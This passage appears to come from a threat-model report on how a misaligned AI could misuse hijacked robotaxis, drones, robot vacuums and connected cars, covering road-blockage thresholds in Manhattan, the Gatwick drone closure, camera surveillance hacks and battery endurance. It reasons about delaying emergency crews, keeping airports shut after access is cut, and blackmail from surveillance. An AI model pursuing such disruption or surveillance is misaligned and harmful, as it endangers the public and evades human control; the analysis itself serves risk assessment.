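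With two lanes and six disabled cars per kilometer in each, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs with one car from each lane. The chance that no pair blocks the road is 0.972 to the 36th power, or about 36%, so the chance of a blockage is about 64%. Vivek and colleagues give about 60%. Twelve stopped cars would therefore probably close a kilometer of two-lane road, though they are fewer than 5% of the cars that would fit there bumper to bumper. The same density per lane gives only about a 15% chance on a three-lane road. Halving the density on the two-lane road lowers the chance to about 22%.

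The formula closely matches the simulations. It also matches a test in which Vivek and colleagues took the recorded positions of real cars and picked some at random to count as disabled. This supports the geometry but doesn't show how people would react, because nobody actually stopped those cars. The formula is wrong for single-lane roads (k = 1), where it gives a 100% chance of blockage at any density above zero, even if no disabled car is on the street.

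Vivek and colleagues then applied the formula to a map of Manhattan. For each density of disabled cars, they marked every street as open or blocked according to its probability of being blocked, then checked which intersections drivers could still travel between. Up to about 10 disabled cars per kilometer per lane, only small parts of the network were cut off, and drivers could get to nearly every hospital and fire station from anywhere. Near 13, the network split into separate parts of similar size. Above about 20, almost every street was blocked.

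A density of 13 is about 10% of the cars that Manhattan's streets could hold, or about 30% of all vehicles on the road in medium traffic. With fewer than about 2,500 disabled cars across Manhattan, more than 95% of the links between intersections stayed open. But one area could still be much worse than the rest by chance. In one random run with 2,500 cars, more than 70% of the streets in a single neighborhood were blocked.

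### How real fleets compare

No robotaxi fleet is close to the density at which Manhattan's road network breaks up in the model, which takes 2,500 stopped cars. The San Francisco blackout involved 829 Waymo cars, a third of that number, and about 100 cars stopped in Wuhan, or 4%. Waymo had 1,200 cars in the whole San Francisco region in September 2026, which is still less than half. Its full fleet is larger than 2,500 but is spread over many cities.

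The size of the area matters as much as the number of cars. Manhattan covers about 23 square miles, so 2,500 cars would average about 110 per square mile. If the blackout affected a third of San Francisco's 47 square miles, the 829 cars there amounted to about 50 per square mile, which is closer to the Manhattan figure than the fleet's size suggests. But the cars were not all there at once, and most of their stops ended by themselves. Averaged over Waymo's much larger service area, the density is about four per square mile.

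Growth in Waymo's fleet will narrow the gap. If the company reaches its goal of 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, keeps about 32% of them in the San Francisco region and has half of those on the road at any moment, about 3,200 would be driving there. That would average only about 10 per square mile, though the center of the city would have more.

Private cars are numerous enough to reach the threshold. According to Vivek and colleagues, the four largest carmakers each account for about 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. They calculate that if a hack disabled all of one maker's cars during rush hour, the chance of citywide disruption would be above 40%, and with two makers it would be above 95%. This assumes that every one of those cars can be hacked. If only a fifth have a built-in cellular link, roughly the worldwide share, one maker's connected cars would be about 2% of the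 traffic. The connected share is probably higher among newer American cars and is rising, but cellular links that can unlock a car's doors often cannot stop the car while it is moving.

How carmakers run their networks also affects the result. Vivek and colleagues estimate that if a city's connected cars were divided equally among 20 separate networks, a hack of any one network would have less than a 10% chance of breaking up the city. By contrast, one break-in might reach every car in a robotaxi fleet.

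All these thresholds assume that cars stop wherever they happen to be. An intruder who could steer the cars could choose where they stop, and so might need fewer of them. However, steering cars takes more control and more time than disabling them. A hijacked fleet the size of today's robotaxi fleets would cause a local blockage rather than divide a city.

### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out time, so its disabled cars never move again, and nobody tows them or pushes them aside. In San Francisco, by contrast, more than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on, and crews retrieved most of the others. A hack that disabled cars more thoroughly could leave more of them needing a tow. Empty batteries could do the same, and they stranded several Waymo cars in holiday traffic on July 4, 2026, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026).

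Real drivers also have more options than simulated ones. Cars in the model can change lanes, and the model checks whether another route exists. But the cars can't turn around, use the opposite lane or drive over a curb, as people do when a road is blocked. Emergency services in the model also can't plan around an obstacle. According to The Austin Chronicle, an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, on March 1, 2026, took another route when a Waymo car stopped in front of it. Firefighters then set up a corridor for ambulances.

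Leaving these things out makes the model overestimate how long streets would stay closed, but it also underestimates disruption in other ways. The formula counts only complete blockages, although traffic also backs up behind a partly closed lane. Vivek and colleagues saw this in additional simulations, where traffic slowed at densities below the threshold. They also ignore blockages at intersections, because cars that stop at random points will rarely stop there. In San Francisco, however, cars stopped at intersections because the signals there were dark, and a car in the middle of an intersection can obstruct traffic in several directions.

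The biggest mismatch is that the model measures harm by whether a route exists, so a city with more than 95% of its street links open appears almost unaffected. The ambulance in San Francisco lost 40 minutes under conditions far below any threshold in the model, because one car blocked its way and stayed there after the ambulance staff had asked Waymo to move it. If a misaligned AI needed only to slow down a response for an hour, such delays could matter more than a citywide blockage.

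Stopped vehicles would be an unreliable way to delay emergency crews. San Francisco's fire department received 801 calls in the 24 hours from the morning of the blackout, and its records link three of them to problems with Waymo cars. The true number may be higher because nobody tracked these problems systematically, but most crews evidently got through or found a way around.

Neither outage shows how the time needed to clear the streets grows with the number of cars. In Wuhan, freeing the passengers of about 100 cars took up to two hours. With 2,500 cars, the work might take much more than 25 times as long if tow trucks had to reach them through the blocked streets, or much less if police, bus companies and ordinary drivers helped push the cars.

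## Closing airports with drones

A drone can close an airport without touching anything, and the airport may stay closed after the drone has gone, because people decide whether flights can run. The best-known case is London Gatwick, Britain's second-busiest airport, which closed for about 33 hours just before Christmas 2018. Police never identified an operator, and nothing suggests that a hacker or an AI was involved.

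### Gatwick, December 19 to 21, 2018

The first report, of two drones, came at 9:03 p.m. on Wednesday, December 19, according to International Airport Review's *Flights suspended at Gatwick Airport after drones spotted* (2018). Gatwick closed its only runway, and arriving planes went to other airports. The airport wanted reassurance from the police before reopening. It seems to have reopened briefly at about 3 a.m. on Thursday, but people then reported drones again.

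Gatwick stayed closed all Thursday. Police helicopters searched in daylight but didn't find a drone or its operator. Chris Woodroofe, the airport's chief operating officer, told BBC radio that the police had advised against shooting a drone down because of stray bullets. According to Bloomberg's *London Gatwick Reopens after Mystery Drone Pilot Chaos* (2018), the police had received almost 50 reports of sightings by 4:25 p.m., some of them possibly duplicates. At nightfall the Ministry of Defence sent in soldiers with specialist equipment.

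Gatwick reopened at 6 a.m. on Friday, 33 hours after the first report. Two hours later, 25 planes had left but only three had landed, because many aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. Sussex Police later put the closure at 30 hours, possibly because it left out time within those 33 hours when the runway was open.

Police counted 1,000 affected flights and more than 140,000 affected passengers at Gatwick. BBC's *Gatwick Airport drone attack* describes the flights as cancelled or delayed, though some accounts treat them all as cancelled. The usual figure for the airlines' losses is £50 million, which The Independent extrapolated from the £15 million that easyJet said it had lost, according to *Gatwick's December Drone Closure Cost Airlines $64.5 million* (Detrick, 2019). EasyJet carried 82,000 of the affected passengers, so scaling by passengers gives only about £26 million. The Independent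 must have assumed that other airlines lost more per passenger.

Police arrested a couple from nearby Crawley and released them without charge. The two owned no drones and had been at work during the reported sightings, according to Guernsey Press' *What happened during the Gatwick Airport drone incident?* (2021). Sussex Police later apologized and paid them £200,000.

### Whether a drone was there

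The police case rests on witnesses. Sussex Police received 129 reports of drone activity and judged that 109 came from credible people, including a pilot, airport staff and police officers. The statements describe 12 bursts of activity over the three days, each lasting 7 to 45 minutes. In six of them, witnesses said they clearly saw two drones at once. The police concluded from this that at least two drones had flown and that whoever flew them knew the airport in detail, according to FlightGlobal. They investigated and ruled out 96 people, and said in September 2019 that they had no realistic lines of inquiry left.

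Sceptics point out that the instruments and trained observers at Gatwick detected no drone. sUAS News' *Gatwick drone disruption data delivers* (2023) collects their evidence from replies to freedom-of-information requests. The site serves the drone industry, which resents the Gatwick story, but the replies come from official bodies. Crews of the national police helicopter service, who had thermal cameras, reported no drone at or near Gatwick between December 19 and 31. The UK Airprox Board, which records near misses between aircraft, had no drone reports from around Gatwick in that period. Britain's aviation regulator admitted in 2021 that it did not even have a description of the drone. The only video to emerge probably shows a police drone.

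The lack of near misses proves little, because the runway was closed and there were few planes for a drone to pass near. A helicopter that arrived ten minutes after a sighting could have missed a drone that flew only briefly. It is harder to explain how a drone could appear 12 times in three days at an airport full of police and press photographers, without anyone producing a clear picture.

The detection results are also hard to reconcile with the police account. On the evening of December 20, the Royal Air Force brought in Falcon Shield, a system that includes thermal imaging. Its maker, Leonardo, reports that the RAF found no hostile drones once the system was running, and that it detected all the test drones flown between December 21 and 23. Most of the reported sightings may have come earlier, so this does not show that Wednesday's witnesses were wrong. But the police say there was some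 drone activity on the third day. Either it happened before the system was working, the system missed it, or the witnesses saw something else, perhaps a test drone.

Official records have not settled whether the drone sightings were real. Ian Hudson, who describes himself as a drone expert, appealed after Sussex Police refused to say whether anyone had sighted the drone between 7:00 and 8:15 a.m. on December 20. In *Ian Hudson v The Information Commissioner* (2024), the First-tier Tribunal allowed his appeal and ordered the police to answer if they held the information. The judges ruled only on disclosure, and in their summary they took the sightings as given.

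The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees such requests, issued two decisions in February 2026. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the commissioner found that the Home Office, the interior ministry, probably holds no photographs or video of the incident, though other bodies might. In *Department For Transport* (2026), he told the transport ministry to release material on the lessons of Gatwick that it had withheld on national security grounds, though it may still withhold information connected with security bodies.

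Many people at Gatwick evidently saw something they took for a drone, and some had experience of judging what flies near a runway, but no public physical evidence shows that they were right. A real drone on Wednesday evening may have set off a search in which people mistook other lights for drones. That would fit both the witness reports and the recordings that show no drone, but nobody has shown that it happened.

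### Why the closure can outlast the drone

The accuracy of the reports made little difference to the airport that night, because managers had to decide whether planes could take off and land safely and could not rule out a collision.

American research on drones and aircraft found that a collision with a drone would probably not bring down an airliner. But the possible loss is so large that airports do not accept even a small chance of it. Calder (2023) explains in *Five years on from Gatwick drone disruption, what happened* that a drone hitting a wing would probably only damage it. Pilots worry more about drones hitting windscreens or helicopter rotors, and about an engine sucking in a lithium battery and throwing debris into the rest of the plane.

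NATS, the company that runs most British air traffic control, published a controller's account of another Gatwick closure, on a Sunday, in *Drone disruption at Gatwick*. Controllers first turned arriving planes away from the runway and sent them to two holding areas, where aircraft circle until they can land. These soon began to fill up, so the controllers opened a third, and then had to arrange diversions. Delays continue after the runway opens because diverted planes are in the wrong place for their next flights.

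One believable report can close an airport, and a witness can make one after looking at the sky for a few seconds. Reopening is much harder because somebody has to show that no drone is present over a large area, often in the dark. A drone that has left can return, so a new report makes the last search much less useful as evidence and restarts the wait. At Gatwick, a new report at about 3 a.m. on Thursday closed the airport for another 27 hours.

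By the police's own figures, a drone could account for at most about a quarter of the 33-hour closure. If the shortest of the 12 bursts of sightings lasted 7 minutes and the longest 45, all of them together lasted between about 2 hours and 8 hours 20 minutes. The share is smaller if some bursts fell outside the closure. Most small drones fly for well under an hour on one battery, but battery life did not limit the closure because people kept the airport closed between sightings out of caution.

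According to Calder, Woodroofe later said that the operators clearly had a link into what was going on at the airport. New sightings just as a runway reopens would suggest this. But reports were frequent, so the timing could also be chance, and staff may watch the sky more carefully when they are about to let planes take off.

Gatwick reopened even though no one had caught the drone. A spokeswoman said on Friday morning that the drones might return but that managers were "suitably content" to reopen, Bloomberg reports. The main change overnight was that the airport had equipment watching the sky and the RAF to vouch for it. Leonardo stresses the part played by Falcon Shield, the system it sells, but DW cites a report in The Times that the ministry's equipment included an Israeli system called Drone Dome, so Falcon Shield may not have been solely responsible. sUAS News dates the RAF's arrival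 to the evening of December 21, after the reopening, but Bloomberg's report from that Friday morning places the military there on Thursday night.

### Later closures

Airports still stop flights when someone reports a drone, but usually for an hour or two at most. The 2018 Gatwick closure remains an outlier. Two of the newest figures come from *Flights briefly paused at DC airport as unauthorized drone appears over runway* (Cooper, 2026) and *Maret Montavon beschreibt Leipzig-Halle-Sperrung nach Drohnenfund* (Turner, 2026). The length of the Leipzig/Halle closure is less certain than the rest because Turner's article is on a minor news site.

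| Airport | Date | Length of the stop | Evidence of a drone | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellington | 2018 | 30 minutes | Sighting close to the runway | Bloomberg |
| London Gatwick | December 2018 | About 33 hours | Many witnesses, no drone found | Bloomberg |
| London Heathrow | January 2019 | An hour | Sighting | Detrick |
| London Gatwick | May 2023 | Almost an hour, arrivals | Suspected drone | Calder |
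| Leipzig/Halle | August 2026 | About two hours | Drone found | Turner |
| Reagan National, Washington | September 2026 | About 20 minutes | Reports by two pilots | Cooper |

Several airport closures in the autumn of 2025 lasted longer than an hour. Copenhagen's airport stopped flights for nearly four hours on September 22. Munich's closed on the night of October 2 and again the next evening, partly during hours when it has few flights anyway. Brussels's airport closed twice on the evening of November 4. The police apparently recovered no drone in any of these cases. This list includes only cases that made the news and is not complete.

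Leipzig/Halle is the only closure in the table where the authorities recovered the drone, and it was far more dangerous than anything reported at Gatwick. Shortly before midnight on August 4, 2026, someone saw a flying object near the airport, a major freight hub. The airport closed both runways, several flights were diverted, and a bomb-disposal robot examined an object near the south runway that turned out to be a drone carrying explosives, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Drone with Explosives Found at German Airport* (2026). ABC News' *German airport resumes operations after drone with explosive device found* (2026) reports that the drone lay near a Ukrainian plane and that federal police removed the detonator. Grieshaber and Moulson (2026), in *What to know as Germany investigates an explosive drone*, write that the airport may have narrowly avoided a disaster for the second time in just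 over two years.

According to Turner, flights resumed at 1:55 a.m. The Leipzig drone carried a real bomb, but it closed the airport for only about a sixteenth as long as unconfirmed sightings closed Gatwick. This may be partly because police could find the drone and make it safe, whereas the searchers at Gatwick had nothing to find. The Leipzig case also provides little evidence about hijacked drones, because somebody had to fit that drone with explosives and a hijacked camera drone would carry none.

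The other recent cases look more like smaller versions of Gatwick. On September 16, 2026, two pilots in Washington saw something over the active runway, which one of them called "a drone or something". The airport lies in highly restricted airspace, according to ABC News' *Reports of unauthorized drone briefly pause flights operations at DC airport* (2026), so a legal ban does not prevent such reports. Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Airport Reopens Following Unauthorised Drone Activity* (2026) reports that Luxembourg's airport closed for part of the early morning three days later. Closures may not always be short, however. BRFM's *Flights disrupted after 'illegal and persistent' drone activity near airport* is about a case that appears to have happened in Jersey in the autumn of 2026.

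Some reports turn out to be wrong. In his tribunal case, Hudson cited a supposed drone incursion at East Midlands Airport in 2022 that the police attributed to mistaken sightings. Such corrections rarely get as much attention as the closure. Most of the short closures end without anyone establishing what the witness saw, so the share that involved a real drone is unknown.

### Detection and reopening

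In December 2018 Gatwick had to wait for the armed forces to bring equipment that could find small drones, which ordinary airport radar could not track. A senior officer said the following July that Sussex Police had trained to deal with only one drone at a time. Within two weeks of Gatwick's reopening, it and Heathrow had both ordered their own systems, worth several million pounds according to a Times report cited by DW. Flights at Heathrow stopped for an hour on January 8, 2019, after someone reported a drone. The RAF still brought its own detection equipment, Falcon Shield, and again confirmed that the sky was clear.

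Drone detection shortens a closure because an airport can reopen once it has evidence that the drone has gone, without waiting for sightings to stop. DroneDJ describes an Airbus A321 that came within 40 feet of a drone while landing at Gatwick one February afternoon. The crew had no time to avoid the drone and thought it was obstructing them on purpose. Controllers stopped all flights and resumed them 19 minutes later, when radar showed that the drone had gone. In 2018, Gatwick had relied on reassurance from police officers, who were themselves collecting reports from witnesses. The near miss was probably more dangerous than the 2018 incident.

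Better detection equipment can't remove the problem entirely. A detector with poor coverage may miss a drone, so managers must still decide what to do when a pilot reports one that the detector hasn't found. Smaller airports may have no detectors and may depend on the police to bring them. A false alarm from a detector could presumably close a runway, as a mistaken witness can.

*'Nuisance drones' are in the UK government's crosshairs* (Blake, 2026) reports that, after incidents at Heathrow and at concerts, the British government announced £2 million in November 2026 to help police track drones by an electronic "number plate", a signal that identifies the drone. If a drone were hijacked, its number plate would help to show that a real drone was there, but it would lead police to the owner, who might know nothing about the flight. An innocent owner could suffer badly from being suspected,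 as the couple from Crawley did even without a number plate to link them to a drone.

National policy has changed more slowly than the airports have. In *Beyond 2019*, the barrister Ryan (2026) notes that Britain's only published national strategy against drones dates from October 2019 and is about three and a half years past the end of its planning period. He thinks the strategy was sound when it was published. Who may legally bring a drone down is a separate question, and an airport can often reopen without anyone bringing the drone down.

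### Larger disruptions without drones

Faults in computer systems have stopped far more flights than drones have. In November 2026, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of US flights in 25 years (Associated Press, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, 2026). Several companies and government agencies had outages in the same week, but the government and the companies found no evidence that a cyberattack caused them.

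The effects of a British failure two months earlier are easier to measure. On September 8, 2026, software in NATS's flight data system failed, and controllers limited traffic to keep it safe. NATS (2026) had expected about 8,000 flights that day and handled 6,094. The company counts more than 2,000 delayed, canceled or diverted flights, twice the number at Gatwick in a much shorter time. It attributes the failure to the software rather than to operator error.

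Controllers also reduce traffic as a precaution during a network fault, when they can no longer be sure of keeping planes apart. But engineers know which system has failed and can test whether it works again, without having to prove that the sky is empty. The comparison also suggests that drones are less useful to a misaligned AI than they seem from the Gatwick story, because a drone threatens the runways near it, while a network fault can affect a whole country. Both effects are temporary, and even on September 8 about three quarters of the expected British flights operated.

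### What a closed airport would give an attacker

Closing an airport would gain an attacker time and distract officials. The Gatwick closure drew resources from seven police forces and the military, and the police operation and investigation cost £790,000. It also kept people and cargo from arriving on the day they were due. A closure might therefore help a misaligned AI that needed to keep officials busy for some hours or stop a group of people from travelling. The closure could continue after defenders had cut the AI's access to the drone, because people at the airport might not know this and might still believe there was a threat. Disabled cars could similarly keep a road blocked after the AI had lost access to them.

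A drone operator can only give an airport's managers a reason to stop flights, whereas soldiers who hold the airport can decide which planes land. The managers can reverse their decision whenever they judge that a flight matters more than the risk. They might do so within minutes for an urgent military or medical flight, because a small drone is unlikely to bring down a large plane. Ordinary passengers wait because waiting is safer, but managers might accept more risk in a real national emergency.

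Airlines can also reroute flights when an airport closes. During the Gatwick closure, planes landed at other airports, Ryanair moved its Friday flights to Stansted, and the government suspended a ban on night flights elsewhere in Britain to clear the backlog. Closing many airports at once would leave fewer alternatives, but it would require working drones near each of them, and most privately owned drones are switched off and in storage.

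A closure also gives an attacker little leverage. EasyJet lost £15 million and still expected to meet its profit forecast for the year. Gartzke's phrase "use and lose" fits what came next, since airports learned from Gatwick which defenses they lacked and bought them. An attacker who tried again would face people who had practiced for it and had reason to suspect that the next drone report was part of the same campaign. That suspicion might lead them to reopen sooner or to be more careful, and no case so far shows which.

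## Watching people and places through hijacked cameras

An intruder might be able to watch people through a hijacked machine's cameras without revealing the hijacking, which ramming a crowd or blocking a road would do at once. Cars, drones and household robots already record their surroundings in normal use, so the intruder could look at the recordings without making the machine do anything odd. Nobody has reported an AI doing this for its own ends. The known cases involve security researchers, a few malicious intruders and states at war.

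### What the machines record

A robotaxi needs a view in every direction. Some Waymo cars have as many as 29 cameras, according to NPR's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026). The newest design has 13, along with six radars, several outside microphones and four lidars, which measure distance with laser light. Waymo (2024) gives their range as up to 500 meters. Each camera now has a resolution of 17 megapixels, according to Waymo (2026), so having fewer cameras doesn't mean a worse picture.

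Under its privacy policy, Waymo records video inside the car during trips, but records sound there only when a rider is talking to support staff or has turned on the microphones. The outside microphones are for detecting sirens, and the company has safeguards meant to limit how much speech they pick up. Waymo also collects each trip's route and, with permission, the location of the rider's phone. The policy sets no fixed date for deleting any of this. An intruder wouldn't have to follow these rules, so the car's hardware is a better guide to what an intruder could see and hear.

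An ordinary connected car's most revealing record is often its location history. Robot vacuum cleaners map the rooms they clean, and some have cameras and microphones. Much of the data they gather leaves the home. Ecovacs, a large Chinese maker, collects photos, videos and voice recordings from customers' homes to train its AI, according to an Australian news report quoted in *Insecure Deebot robot vacuums collect photos and audio to train AI*. The company says these customers are "willingly participating" in a program to improve its products. Ecovacs also kept recordings that users had deleted, according to heise online's *Vulnerability in Evovacs vacuum robots allows remote control by hackers*.

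Walking robots can also send data to remote servers. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) describes tests in which the G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, sent data about its own condition to servers in China every 300 seconds without its user's knowledge. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of such research, mentions reports that the G1 also repeatedly captured sound. Camera drones film from above, but only during their short flights.

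### Reading recordings and steering a camera

An intruder could view the footage a vehicle or drone already records, or move the machine to point its camera at something. Viewing the footage requires access to the recordings, which are often on a company's servers, but not control of the machine's movement. The recordings can also show what happened a week earlier, but only in places the machine happened to pass.

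404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car* reports that Los Angeles police used footage from a Waymo robotaxi that happened to be there when a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled. People in Britain can ask Waymo for about 30 seconds of blurred exterior video from a particular place and time, so the company evidently stores footage in a searchable form.

Live video gives an intruder more information, even without control of the steering. Cruise's *Cameras inside the car for safety and support* describes how support staff at the company, a former competitor of Waymo, could open live video from inside a car during a support call. In July 2026, Waymo reported two 15-year-olds to police in San Mateo, California. Police said the teenagers had been drinking and shooting toy guns from a Waymo car. Police told NPR that Waymo's systems had detected the behavior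 and that the company then disabled the car. An operator can therefore learn what passengers are doing while they are still in the car, and an intruder with the same access might too.

Steering a robotaxi toward something takes much more control than watching through its cameras. The operator can also see that the car has left its route, so an intruder who wanted to stay hidden would have good reason not to steer.

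### Vacuum cleaners, robot dogs and parked cars

In early 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal was trying to drive his new robot vacuum, a Romo from the Chinese drone maker DJI, with a game controller. He gained owner access to nearly 7,000 other Romos in 24 countries through DJI's servers, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. A social media post quoted in the article puts the number above 10,000. Azdoufal could watch live video, switch on microphones, and see floor plans and approximate locations. He had used an AI coding assistant, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, warns that such tools help people with less technical knowledge find flaws like this one.

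DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* states that the company found the flaw itself in late January, saw no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data, and believes most of the activity it observed came from researchers' tests. DJI installed fixes automatically on February 8 and 10. The first fix was incomplete. DroneXL (2026) recounts that shortly after a DJI spokesperson said the problem was solved, Azdoufal showed that thousands of vacuums were still sending him data. The date the flaw first appeared isn't public, but the Romo only went on sale in 2025.

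Unitree's Go1 robot dogs were exposed for longer. They connected to a remote maintenance service that the company had not told owners about. Researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that outsiders could locate the dogs and watch live video from any that were online, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). In some cases, outsiders could also have controlled the dog. The researchers identified 1,919 of the dogs, ZME Science reports, and those belonging to MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon may have been exposed at some point.

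A researcher had publicly warned about the service in December 2023. More than a year later, Unitree withdrew the access key, according to heise online's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover*. The company then shut the service down and said that hackers had obtained the key illegally. Makris told Axios that he couldn't tell whether Unitree had meant to build a way of spying or had been careless.

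By far the largest of these exposures involved movement data rather than camera footage. Cariad, Volkswagen's software subsidiary, left data from about 800,000 electric cars accessible to outsiders, according to heise online's *Stored in the cloud*. For 460,000 of the cars, the data was precise enough to reveal how their drivers lived, and for some makes it was accurate to 10 centimeters. Electrek (2024) reports that the owners included German politicians and suspected intelligence staff, and that the data also covered the Hamburg police's electric cars.

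Volkswagen didn't notice the exposed data for months, according to CyberInsider. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the company on November 26, 2024, and Cariad reacted within hours. Cariad said it had no sign that anyone else had looked at the data, though its analysis was not yet complete. An intruder could have used the data to learn a great deal about these drivers, but not to move their cars.

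Fixing a flaw also doesn't remove the access a company gives its own staff. In November 2024, Sam Curry and Shubham Shah found that they could look up any connected Subaru in the United States, Canada or Japan. Curry writes in *Hacking Subaru* that they could retrieve a year of the car's locations, accurate to 5 meters, and unlock or start it remotely. He does not list steering. Subaru fixed the flaw within 24 hours, according to ThaiCERT's *A vulnerability in Subaru Starlink allows remote hacking of vehicles* (2025). But Curry points out in an article by Kumar Hemant that Subaru employees could still look up a year of a customer's movements. Subaru said its employees need the data to help first responders, but Curry thinks that doesn't require such a long history.

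### The same robot, loud and silent

Two incidents involving the Ecovacs Deebot X2 robot vacuum show how much an intruder's behavior affects whether anyone notices. *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (2024), a report by Australia's ABC News, describes a series of hijackings in the United States in May 2024. Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, heard fragments of a voice from his robot and saw in the app that a stranger was using its camera. He changed his password and restarted the robot. Almost at once it moved again, and a voice shouted racist abuse in front of his 13-year-old son. Swenson switched it off, took it to the garage and never used it again.

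An X2 in Los Angeles chased its owner's dog the same day, and a few days later an owner in El Paso unplugged another X2 that was shouting slurs. Each of these owners could see or hear that something was wrong, and two of them ended the hijacking by cutting the power. Nobody knows how many robots the intruders reached.

Later that year the Australian journalist Julian Fell watched through an X2 with its owner's consent, as he describes in *We hacked a robot vacuum, and could watch live through its camera* (Fell, 2024). He sat in a park in Brisbane while a security researcher in Germany helped him hack the robot. Photos of the owner, Sean Kelly, making coffee in his office kitchen appeared on Fell's laptop. The robot went on cleaning, played no warning sound and kept no trace of the intrusion. Kelly had agreed to be watched but was still shocked when the robot addressed him by name. The researcher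 had reported the flaw to Ecovacs ten months earlier, and the company was still promising an update for the X2.

Swenson said that quiet watching would have been much worse than the shouting. Fell's short test shows that silent watching is possible, but not how long it could go on. The Volkswagen data was exposed for months, though apparently nobody was exploiting it. Israel reportedly watched through fixed cameras in Tehran for years, which is better evidence that long-term watching is possible.

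Silent watching can still be discovered. Sending out video uses network capacity, and a company may notice one account requesting data from thousands of machines. It can then usually cut the intruder off. We can't tell from the known cases how long such watching typically lasts, because they exclude any that was never discovered.

### What information cannot do alone

On February 28, 2026, an Israeli airstrike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent* (Kang and Mednick, 2026) reports that hacked street cameras helped Israel find him. One of its two anonymous sources said that Israel had been reading the feeds from almost all of Tehran's traffic cameras for years. At least one camera showed where people parked near the leadership compound, and software helped work out their addresses, their routes to work and who guarded them. Israel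 had planned the attack for months and brought it forward after learning that Khamenei would be in the compound that morning. The Israeli prime minister's office did not respond to the reporters' questions.

The cameras helped Israel decide where and when to strike, but they could not have hurt anyone without the aircraft. Israel also disrupted phone towers near the compound so that warnings would not reach Khamenei's guards, according to The JC. The cameras were only one source of intelligence among several. A former Israeli security official told Kang and Mednick that such operations also rely on undercover agents and bugged conversations, and that cameras are especially useful for confirming who someone is.

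This fits Gartzke's argument that cyberattacks mostly help those who already have strong forces. A misaligned AI might be very good at surveillance, because software can now search huge amounts of video for a person or vehicle in real time, which once took teams of analysts weeks or months. But the AI would have no aircraft to send afterwards. It could use what it saw to time the actions of any machines it had hijacked, or to follow how people were responding to them.

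Intimidation is harder to dismiss because it can work without any machines. *Der Spiegel*, which broke the Volkswagen story, pointed out that blackmailers could have used the data to see whose cars regularly stopped at a brothel, a prison or an addiction clinic. People an AI frightened or blackmailed might do things for it that no hijacked car could. But they might also go to the police, and a threat based on private information would show the victim that someone had been watching. The AI would then lose secrecy, which is the main advantage of watching people this way.

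An intruder can keep copies of recordings after defenders cut off its access, but the information goes out of date as people change their habits. Michigan Public's *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* (2026) reports that before the war began, Israeli generals moved their cars from their usual parking spots in case Iranian spotters were looking. Kelly now puts a dishcloth over his vacuum cleaner when he isn't using it. Such precautions are easy, but people take them only if they suspect that someone may be watching.

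### Fixed cameras and phones already see more

Analysts estimate that the world has more than a billion security cameras, three times as many as a decade ago. The security engineer Paul Marrapese told Kang and Mednick that a scan in 2026 found nearly three million unprotected camera feeds. That is roughly 23 times the 130,000 or so cameras that Waymo's 4,488 cars would have if each had 29. That count of Waymo's cameras is too high, because its newest cars have 13.

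A fixed camera also watches the same place all day. A robotaxi driving straight past at 15 miles an hour would be within 500 meters of a given spot for at most two and a half minutes, and in a city, buildings would block its view of the spot for much of that time. Many cars passing one after another would fill some of the gaps, but even in San Francisco, Waymo's cars are too spread out to fill most of them.

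A phone is usually better than a car for following one person, because people keep it with them after they park and go indoors. In Tehran, Israel reportedly used access to mobile phone networks alongside the cameras (The Week, 2026). In 2025, more than 20 agencies also warned of a Russian campaign against fixed, internet-connected cameras at logistics and technology companies, Security Management reports. These cases are only weak evidence that vehicles are less useful to spies than phones and fixed cameras, because most of the places these states were watching have few or no robotaxis.

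Hijacked machines would add most to surveillance where there are few fixed cameras, especially inside homes. Unlike a phone lying on a table, a robot vacuum can move from room to room and map the floor plan. It films from floor level, though. In Fell's test, some photos showed Kelly's face, and others were taken as the vacuum passed his ankles. A robotaxi could film its own passengers or a street without cameras.

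## How long fuel, batteries and upkeep last

An intruder who hijacked civilian vehicles and drones would lack the fuel trucks, mechanics and spare parts that an army brings. The machines would have only the energy already in their batteries and tanks, unless people or automatic equipment recharged or refuelled them. Without that, some would stop within an hour and others after about two days, even if defenders did nothing.

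### The endurance formula

Endurance is how long a machine can keep working on the energy it carries:

endurance = usable energy ÷ average power drawn

Dividing a battery's energy in watt-hours by the power drawn in watts gives the running time in hours. The Mavic 4 Pro, a consumer camera drone, has a 95 watt-hour battery, according to the retailer Gladstone HiFi's page *DJI Mavic 4 Pro 512GB Creator Combo*. DJI, its maker, gives a maximum flight time of 51 minutes, or 0.85 hours, so the drone must draw about 112 watts on average.

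Most real flights are shorter than the 51 minutes DJI measured in a wind tunnel. In that test, the drone flew at a steady 20 miles an hour in simulated calm air until its battery forced it to land. A pilot who keeps a fifth of the battery in reserve would get about 41 minutes.

Cargo shortens flights further. The power a drone needs to hover rises roughly with its weight to the power of 1.5, so a parcel that makes the drone 20% heavier increases the power needed by about 31% and cuts the flight time by about 24%. A bigger battery adds less flight time than its extra capacity suggests because the drone has to lift the battery too. Drones with wings can stay up longer because holding up the same weight takes less power with a wing than with rotors.

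Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot walks for about 90 minutes on its 564-watt-hour battery, according to the company's *Spot Specifications*. It lasts 180 minutes with its motors off and its power on, so a robot that only watched through its cameras would still run down within hours.

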